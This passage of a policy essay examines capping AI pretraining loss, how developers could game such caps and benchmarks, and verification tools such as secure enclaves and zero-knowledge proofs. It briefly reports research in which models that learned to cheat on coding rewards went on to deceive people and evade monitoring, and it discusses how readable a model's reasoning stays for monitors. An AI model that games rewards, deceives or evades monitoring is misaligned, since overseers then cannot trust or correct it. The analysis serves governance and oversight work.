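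Kaplan's second objection was that companies could easily game the limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he thought companies could adjust training to worsen a model's loss at almost no cost and without weakening the model.

The third was that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained by reward learns whatever earns the reward, including cheating if the exercise has a flaw. 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic uses thousands of such exercises and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In research from November 2025, the company had found that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, as 极客慢生活 recalled in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026). Companies could also use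 the waiting period to find better training methods, a point Lorica (2026) highlighted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Their models might then improve suddenly once the limit was lifted.

However, a limit on pretraining loss might keep models' reasoning readable, even if companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence that models with lower pretraining loss can do more work without writing their reasoning down. Whether the limit would make AI safer depends on whether unreadable reasoning is worse than bad habits learned from faulty rewards.

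Kaplan instead proposed tracking three other measures alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Developers could combine these measures with a suggestion from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait for some time after finishing a new model before using internal models capable of advancing the frontier to develop stronger AI. Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, according to The Rupture Brief, and offered to collaborate on shared measures.

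His measures would capture gains that pretraining loss doesn't reflect, but companies could game them too. A developer could make a model do badly on a capability test, and estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend on the company's own records.

### How much a cap would slow progress

Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how fast AI would improve if pretraining stood still. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, for which he could obtain both the finished model and the base model, the version that exists after pretraining. He measured each base model's loss himself. Then he fitted an equation that predicts a finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and the release date:

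score = a + b × loss + c × date.

Among models with the same loss, scores rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year (the coefficient c, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier as a whole rose by 13.3 points a year, so models with a fixed loss improved 52 percent as fast, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent. At these rates, two years under a cap would bring a gain of about 14 points instead of 27.

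Ivanov concluded that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. This assumes that the result holds for the leading closed models, which he considered far from certain. In his data, companies were free to improve pretraining, but under a cap they would move staff and chips to the later stages, and progress there would probably speed up.

Distillation, which mostly helps after pretraining, adds another uncertainty. If some of the open-weight models improved by learning from the answers of stronger closed ones, part of the 6.9 points came from progress in those closed models, which a cap on everyone would also slow. Newer models also tend to have both better pretraining and better later training, so the two effects are hard to separate with only 19 models. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest, because it didn't fit on his machine.

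### Meeting a cap without limiting ability

A company close to the limit could appear further from it by changing its tokenizer. Suppose a test file has 1,000 characters, and a model's total loss over the file is 190. If the tokenizer divides the file into 250 tokens, the loss is 190/250 = 0.76 per token. If a new tokenizer uses longer tokens and divides the file into only 200, an equally good model has a loss of 0.95 per token. Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which would make them look much closer to any fixed limit in a naive comparison. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this problem, since both models then score 0.19. Ivanov made a similar correction in his study.

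The choice of test text is harder to police. Code often contains passwords and random identifiers that no model could guess. If such strings make up 1 percent of the tokens and each has a loss of 10, a model that scores 0.76 on everything else scores

0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.85.

No outsider could detect this if the code is private. A broad mixture of texts would leave less room for such choices. Ivanov got similar results with web text, code and miscellaneous data, although individual datasets agreed less well. His result also weakens the criticism that recent models do well on OpenAI's record only because their developers train them on more code.

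Developers could also raise the measured loss by changing the model. Ivanov and Larsen et al. both give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. If it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test makes its loss infinite, even if it is otherwise very capable. A less extreme version would be harder to notice. If one token in 500 contains a Z and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a billion, its loss rises by about 20.7/500 = 0.04. That would hide three months of progress at the pace METR measured for 2026, or almost two years at the earlier pace.

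A less artificial method would be to leave most code out of pretraining and teach programming afterwards. The base model would do badly on a test made of code, but the finished model might program as well as if code had been included from the start. The developer could have a legitimate technical reason for doing this, so an inspector who discovered it could not be sure that the purpose was evasion.

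### When the worse score is the better one

Lower loss indicates a stronger model, so a developer gains by reporting a low loss in a ranking and a high one near a cap. Suppose loss may not fall below 0.70 and a model's true loss is 0.68. A company that wants to impress investors might report 0.66, while one that wants permission to continue might report 0.71. An observer used to advertising, who assumed that companies always understate loss by 0.02, would correct the second figure to 0.73, which is further from the true loss than the reported figure.

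Under a limit based on pretraining loss, developers would also lose the incentive to contaminate their training data with the test text. Doing so lowers the loss, which would help in a ranking but brings the model closer to the limit. They would instead have a reason to filter out the test text and anything resembling it. Keeping the text secret, the usual protection against inflated benchmark scores, would do little against a developer trying to make its model look weak.

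Even if an inspector runs the model on new text and finds a loss of 0.75, the company may still have a better model that it hasn't shown, or a version of the same model without a deliberate flaw.

A company far from the limit would gain little by overstating its loss, so distortion would be most likely among the leading developers, whose ability matters most to a government. Those developers also have a reason to look strong, because they need customers and investors. The two motives could partly cancel out if regulators, customers and investors all relied on the same number. But a company could report a high loss to its regulator and advertise excellent benchmark scores to its customers, and Kaplan's table shows that both could be accurate.

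### If governments adopted the number

Pachocki addressed his proposal to developers rather than states. If the United States and China wrote such a limit into an agreement, they would first have to define it, because a loss level measured on one company's private code has no equivalent at another company. They could require all developers to measure loss on the same text, or limit how far each developer's loss may fall from its level on a chosen date.

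The second option avoids comparisons between companies, but it would reward them for understating their starting loss. Suppose the agreement allows a fall of 0.05, and a company's true loss is 0.75. If it reports 0.73, its limit becomes 0.68. If it later overstates its loss by 0.02, it can reach a true loss of 0.66 while reporting 0.68. That is a fall of 0.09, almost twice the permitted amount. The company would therefore have a reason to overstate its capability until the starting date and understate it afterwards.

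Under a common absolute limit, the leader would have to stop first and its rivals could catch up. A relative limit, which would allow every country the same further fall in loss, would leave the leader ahead in pretraining. A country that believed it was behind would therefore have reason to prefer the absolute limit, while the leading country would have reason to prefer the relative one.

Open-weight developers would be easiest to inspect. Ivanov calculated the loss of Chinese and other base models without their developers' help, which nobody can do for a closed American model. A developer could avoid such inspection by publishing only its finished model, because later training changes a model's predictions and obscures the original loss. For closed models, foreign officials would need access to the laboratory or have to trust its reports. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote in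 an essay on 30 November that their company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief observed that they named no outside verifier or government overseer in the essay.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws in the United States, Europe, Britain and China were largely based on the assumption that AI would advance through larger pretraining runs, when companies were turning to methods that let models reason for longer. A limit on pretraining loss would also miss advances made through these methods.

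A limit on pretraining loss would catch improvements that a limit on computing power misses. If a company learns to train a better predictor with the same number of chips, its loss falls while its use of computing power stays the same. 凤凰网 reported that Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A rule that covered only larger runs would have missed them.

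### The case for an imperfect measure

Mowshowitz agreed that loss misses "at least half the picture" and that scores from different companies are hard to compare, but he wanted every leading developer to publish them. He argued that the change in loss between successive models in the same family matters most at first, and that a company can measure this using its private code. He also complained that Anthropic, which preferred tests of capability, had not named a concrete alternative. Kaplan replied four days later and named several things to track, but not the levels at which a company should stop.

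Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They thought this would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a better system. They also thought loss would be harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because loss is at least a definite number. Ivanov similarly argued that halving the rate of progress could be worthwhile, even without a halt.

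This defence is strongest when the limit is only one of several. A cap on loss alone could do harm if Kaplan is right about reinforcement learning, because companies would replace a safer kind of progress with a more dangerous one. Publishing loss curves without a cap carries less risk, and it creates a baseline that would be hard to recover later. The curves from OpenAI and Anthropic date from before any limit existed. If a company's loss later stopped falling just above an agreed limit while its models kept improving as fast as before, outsiders could compare it with the earlier curves.

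## Making indicators harder to game

A limit on pretraining loss would fail if developers could easily disguise how good their models are, and the same problem affects benchmarks, leaderboards and lag estimates. Evaluators have several remedies, but each makes only some forms of gaming harder.

| Remedy | What it makes harder | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | Training on the questions | Outsiders cannot check the questions |
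| Tests fixed in advance | Dropping unwelcome results | Evaluators may be stuck with a faulty test |
| Publishing every variant's score | Showing only the best of many versions | Developers reveal unfinished work |
| Replacing questions regularly | Memorizing old questions | Expert time, and weaker comparisons over time |
| Equal computing budgets | Winning through extra attempts | Some models do worse than they could |
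| Several measures at once | Concentrating on one test | Someone has to choose the weights |
| Independent proxies | False reporting by the developer | They measure ability only indirectly |

### Keeping developers from practising on the test

A held-out test works only while its questions stay secret. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is almost entirely private, but that OpenAI funded it and has access to some of the problems and solutions. Private tests are also hard for outsiders to check. Anyone who wants to verify an answer to one of FrontierMath's unsolved problems has to buy access to the checking software (*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, 2026).

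Evaluators can replace questions before they leak. The consortium MLCommons keeps unused questions in reserve for its safety benchmark, AILuminate, so that it can rotate them in. Hard questions take a long time to write. *First Proof*, by 11 mathematicians, uses ten questions from their unpublished research and estimates that a typical mathematician might produce only a few such questions a year. If a model solves half of a ten-question test, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or 16 percentage points, so a test this small can distinguish only models that differ widely in ability.

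New questions also make it harder to measure progress. Suppose the same models average 62 percent on the old questions and 55 on the new ones. An evaluator might conclude that the new questions are harder and add 7 points to every new score. But if the models had memorized some of the old answers, their old scores were inflated, and the adjustment would inflate the new scores too.

### Fixing the rules before the results

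Evaluators can also commit to their tests and methods before they see any results. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of public testing bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends as best practice that evaluators approve their experiments and draft their report before they start work on the model. Evaluators can still choose a slanted set of tests at the outset, as the dispute over CAISI's selection showed.

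Evaluators can also inflate a score by accident if they adjust their instructions to a model until it does well on the same questions they report. The guide suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for adjusting instructions and keeping the rest for the final result. Scoring fewer questions makes the result noisier. If a test has 200 questions and the evaluator reports only 50 of them, the standard error for a model that solves half rises from 3.5 to 7 percentage points.

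Giving every model the same computing budget stops a developer from comparing its model's tenth attempt with a rival's first. In its test of DeepSeek V4, CAISI allowed each model 1 million tokens per task on PortBench and on its hacking puzzles, and 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified, with different kinds of token weighted differently. CAISI acknowledged that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in budget, instructions and agent program. A government worried about cyberattacks also needs to know what a model could do with a larger budget, so publishing both an equal-budget score and a best-effort score would help.

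Singh and colleagues urged the Arena leaderboard to permanently publish every variant's score and to limit each developer to about three private variants at a time. Under the assumptions used earlier, luck would add about 5 points to the score of the best of three identical copies, compared with 13 for the best of 27. A developer could still pay its own panel of voters to compare dozens of versions and then enter the winner. The developer would not benefit from lucky votes on Arena this way, but it would keep the advantage of having searched harder for a popular style.

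### Several measures and outside data

As with proxies for economic growth, combining several tests helps only if their errors differ. For capability tests, this means that different developers must be good at gaming different tests. In the earlier example with stakes of 2, gaming caused half the variation in scores. Suppose an evaluator averages three such tests and developers inflate each as much as before. If skill at gaming each test is unrelated to skill at gaming the others, the gaming variance falls from 100 to 33, and the share of variation that reflects true capability rises from 50 to 75 percent. If the same developers are good at gaming all three, the share stays at 50 percent. Ten public coding benchmarks may therefore give little more protection than one, since the same developers could be good at gaming all ten.

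Independent proxies can provide a different kind of check. Frey (2021), in *Governments Manipulate Data*, recommended that the public use such data to guard against manipulated official statistics. For AI, these proxies could include how much people use a model through independent services, what they pay for it and how many chips its developer has bought.

Usage, price and chip counts are each poor measures of ability by themselves. People may use a weak model because it is cheap, and a company can set a low price by accepting losses. Chip counts show roughly how much training a developer can do, but they leave out smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. A high price combined with heavy use is harder to fake. Kimi K3 had both, though Moonshot could not serve all its customers, partly because it was short of chips. Researchers could estimate the errors in these proxies by first trying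 them on open-weight models, whose ability anyone can test.

### Why a gameable score should get less weight

A government can also reduce gaming by responding less strongly to scores. In the same example, observers who correctly allow for gaming raise their estimate of a developer by 0.68 points for each extra point it reports. Frankel and Kartik proved that a decision-maker who can commit in advance does better with a smaller response, which is 0.59 points here.

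Lowering the weight β reduces the error from gaming, which contributes 100β⁴ to the average squared error, but it also gives developers too little credit for real differences in ability, which contributes 100(1 − β)². The gaming error grows quickly with β because a higher weight both encourages developers to inflate more and makes the decision-maker respond more to the inflation.

| Weight on each reported point | Error from ignoring real differences | Error from gaming | Total |
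|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore scores) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.59 (best commitment) | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| 0.68 (correct discounting without commitment) | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| 1 (face value) | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The promise is hard to keep. Developers who expect a weight of 0.59 inflate their scores less than usual, so once the scores are reported, they should get a weight of 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would cut the total error to 26. But if developers foresee the switch, they will inflate more from the start, and the decision-maker will end up back at 0.68 with an error of 32. A published licensing formula that officials cannot easily change would be more credible than their assurance that they will not take benchmarks too seriously.

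Frankel and Kartik cite a field experiment by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, which did not concern AI, as evidence that it helps to design decision rules with manipulation in mind. The improvement in the example is modest, and a government that gives scores less weight removes only the stakes it created itself. Customers and investors have little reason to do the same, just as a bank has little reason to ignore useful credit data when it would lose business to a bank that uses it.

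### What a penalty would have to cost

Suppose that inflating a score gains a developer 10 units, and that audits catch one case in five. A penalty P then costs a cheat P/5 on average, so cheating stops paying only if

P/5 > 10, or P > 50.

If a developer that is caught also loses the 10 it gained, it keeps the gain only four times in five. Its expected gain is then 8, so the penalty needs to exceed 8/0.2 = 40. Catching two cases in five instead of one would lower the original threshold from 50 to 25.

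Raising the penalty can drive away honest developers because auditors make mistakes, even though it looks cheaper than running more audits. If auditors wrongly convict one honest developer in 50, each honest developer loses an average of 1 unit under a penalty of 50. Under a penalty of 500, each would lose an average of 10, as much as a cheat stands to gain, and many honest developers would refuse to take part.

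Within a country, a legislature can require audits and set penalties. From 2028, an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Letting companies choose their own auditors weakens such schemes. Miles Brundage, who runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on AI audits, has raised the possibility of making companies pay for audits without letting them choose the auditor.

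Nobody has comparable authority between states. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) concedes that an international AI regulator may not be realistic in the near term. The United States could sanction a Chinese developer for inflating its scores, but other governments might not believe the accusation because the United States would benefit from it. China would have the same problem if it accused an American company.

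Loss of credibility can deter cheating without a court. If being believed is worth 12 units a quarter to a developer, and other governments ignore its reports for five quarters after exposing it, the developer loses 60 units, enough to deter cheating in the example. This works only if those governments can confirm the offence themselves and the developer expects to need their trust again. A company about to sell shares, or a government entering its last negotiation before an election, may care much more about this quarter's number than about being trusted later.

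### Secret questions and rival governments

When test questions are secret, a rival government has to trust the examiner. Officials in Beijing cannot tell whether PortBench is a fair test, or whether CAISI has let American companies see the questions. Washington would have the same doubts about a secret Chinese test. Friendly governments can be uneasy too. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that governments do not want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments.

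The two countries could write a test together. Suppose each writes half the questions and leaks them to its own developers, whose scores on that half rise by 10 points.

| | American questions | Chinese questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model, true level 70 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Chinese model, true level 60 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| US lead | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The average gap is correct because the leaks cancel out. If only the American half had leaked, the average gap would be 15 points. In either case, the difference between the halves would suggest a leak, although it could also arise because the two countries tested different skills.

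No such test appears to exist, but experts from both countries have contributed to a joint text. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) received technical feedback from a panel that included a Chinese nominee. The United States is not listed among the countries that nominated panel members, although Americans were among the writers. Agreeing on a summary of published research is also much easier than agreeing on a score that might affect chip exports.

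An examiner could use a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, to show that they did not change the questions after seeing the results. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the file. The examiner would publish the fingerprint before the test and the question file afterwards, so that anyone could recalculate the fingerprint and compare. Adding random characters to the file before hashing it would stop people from guessing short questions and checking their guesses against the fingerprint.

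Publishing all the questions makes a test unusable for future evaluations. An examiner could instead publish a separate cryptographic fingerprint of each of 500 questions, then let the rival government pick 50 at random to open. If a tenth of the 500 were unfair, the rival would have a more than 99 percent chance of opening at least one of them, and the other 450 questions would stay secret. But inspecting a question does not reveal whether the examiner's own developers had already seen it.

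*First Proof* tried a similar sequence in public. Abouzaid and colleagues published ten questions with encrypted answers, then released the answers on 13 February 2026. They had already tested many of the questions on OpenAI's and Google's models with data sharing for training switched off, but knew that Google would keep the data for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. They set no rules for taking part and did not grade the results. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a more formal benchmark, in which the organisers tested and graded four systems themselves. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, American and European academics built the other three, and no Chinese developer took part.

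Publishing a test's answers later would be unsafe if they concerned a subject such as biological weapons. *Hashmarks* describes a protocol for testing models on such subjects without revealing the correct answers.

Institutes in several countries could also each run their own secret test. A government that distrusts one examiner might accept a result that five had reached independently. The NAAIMES network includes the United States and Britain but not China, and its members share methods, so they may make the same mistakes. Few of them can test the strongest closed models. According to CEPA, when Anthropic first held back Claude Mythos, Britain's institute was the only non-American body with access to evaluate its safety. A Chinese institute could already run its own tests on open-weight models without anyone's permission.

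### Testing a secret model with secret questions

A secure enclave, a protected area inside a computer's chips, can keep the examiner's questions secret from the developer and the developer's model secret from the examiner. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. The enclave uses this key to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running, and both parties check the fingerprint before they send their encrypted files. The enclave then runs the test, releases the results the parties agreed to share, and shuts down.

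In August 2026 Google announced the first double-blind test of a commercial language model. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, with unused AILuminate questions, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), written for Google, says that the evaluators could not see the model's parameters and that Google could not see the questions. An earlier trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2024 used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote the software for both the 2024 trial and the 2026 tests.

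*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that encryption alone was not enough, because Google and the evaluators each had to supply programs they did not want the other to read. A hidden program could copy secrets out of the enclave. The solution restricts hidden code to approved functions that cannot send data outside it. The reported computing overhead was less than 5 percent. Legal agreements and code review took more effort.

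The pilot did not fully follow its design. MINT Research reports that rebuilding Gemini from open components was too large a task, so AVERI agreed to run some code that it could not inspect. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's report. AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence, and the public never saw a score. The pilot showed that the procedure can run on a real product, but it produced no new indicator for a foreign government to use.

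Rival governments would need stronger assurances. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the protection fails if the cloud provider and the chipmaker collude against a user. Both were American in this pilot, so Chinese officials would have to believe that Washington could not compel them to collude. Placing the machine in a neutral country would help, but whoever holds it might attack it physically. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built an earlier prototype and also acknowledged in *Attestable Audits* (2025) that users still depend on the hardware suppliers.

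Interest in the method is growing anyway. CAISI (2026) announced a research agreement with OpenMined in March. *Auditor in a box* proposes using an open-source language model inside an enclave as the auditor, and mentions two states that distrust each other as possible users. Such an auditor could read both sides' secrets and release only its verdict.

### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it or relying on a trusted chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used such proofs to show that a model with secret parameters had achieved a stated score. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the parameters, the score and a proof that links them. A customer can later demand a proof that an answer came from a model with the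 same fingerprint. This would expose a company that advertised one version of a model and supplied another, as Meta did with Llama 4.

South and colleagues demonstrated the method on small models because creating the proofs takes far more computation than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full proof can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. At 300 seconds per query, a 500-question test would need about 42 hours of proving. Kimi K3 is larger still, with trillions of parameters. Anchuri and colleagues instead check samples of the computation, which cuts the time to milliseconds but replaces a full proof with a statistical argument.

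Another proposed method might suit two rivals. Two competing servers run the same model, and if their answers differ, a referee repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until it finds the step where they diverged. The referee can then check that step without repeating the whole computation. A dispute over a million steps would need about 20 rounds of halving.

These proofs show that a particular model produced a particular score, but they cannot show that the model had never seen the questions, that the test measured anything useful, or that the developer had no better model.

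### What the remedies do not reach

A developer can submit its second-best model to a properly run test and keep its best one private. Giving outside assessors access to the laboratory would make this harder. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has proposed that assessors examine intermediate versions during training as well as the finished model. Apollo wants to find misbehaviour that later training might hide, but assessors with that access would also be more likely to learn of an unreleased model. Developers would have to agree to let them in, and would be even less willing to admit a foreign government's assessors.

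Test rules do not control when a company launches a product, but government agencies could at least promise to publish results a fixed number of days after finishing a test, much as statistical offices announce release dates in advance. Such a promise would have made the 2026 pause in CAISI's reports an obvious breach, though it would not have stopped officials from ordering the pause.

Officials can also quote a sound evaluation selectively, as Lutnick did when he left out the benchmarks on which DeepSeek was close. An evaluator could respond by reporting results for each field separately, without an overall estimate of the lag, but an official who wanted a single number would probably take one from another index.
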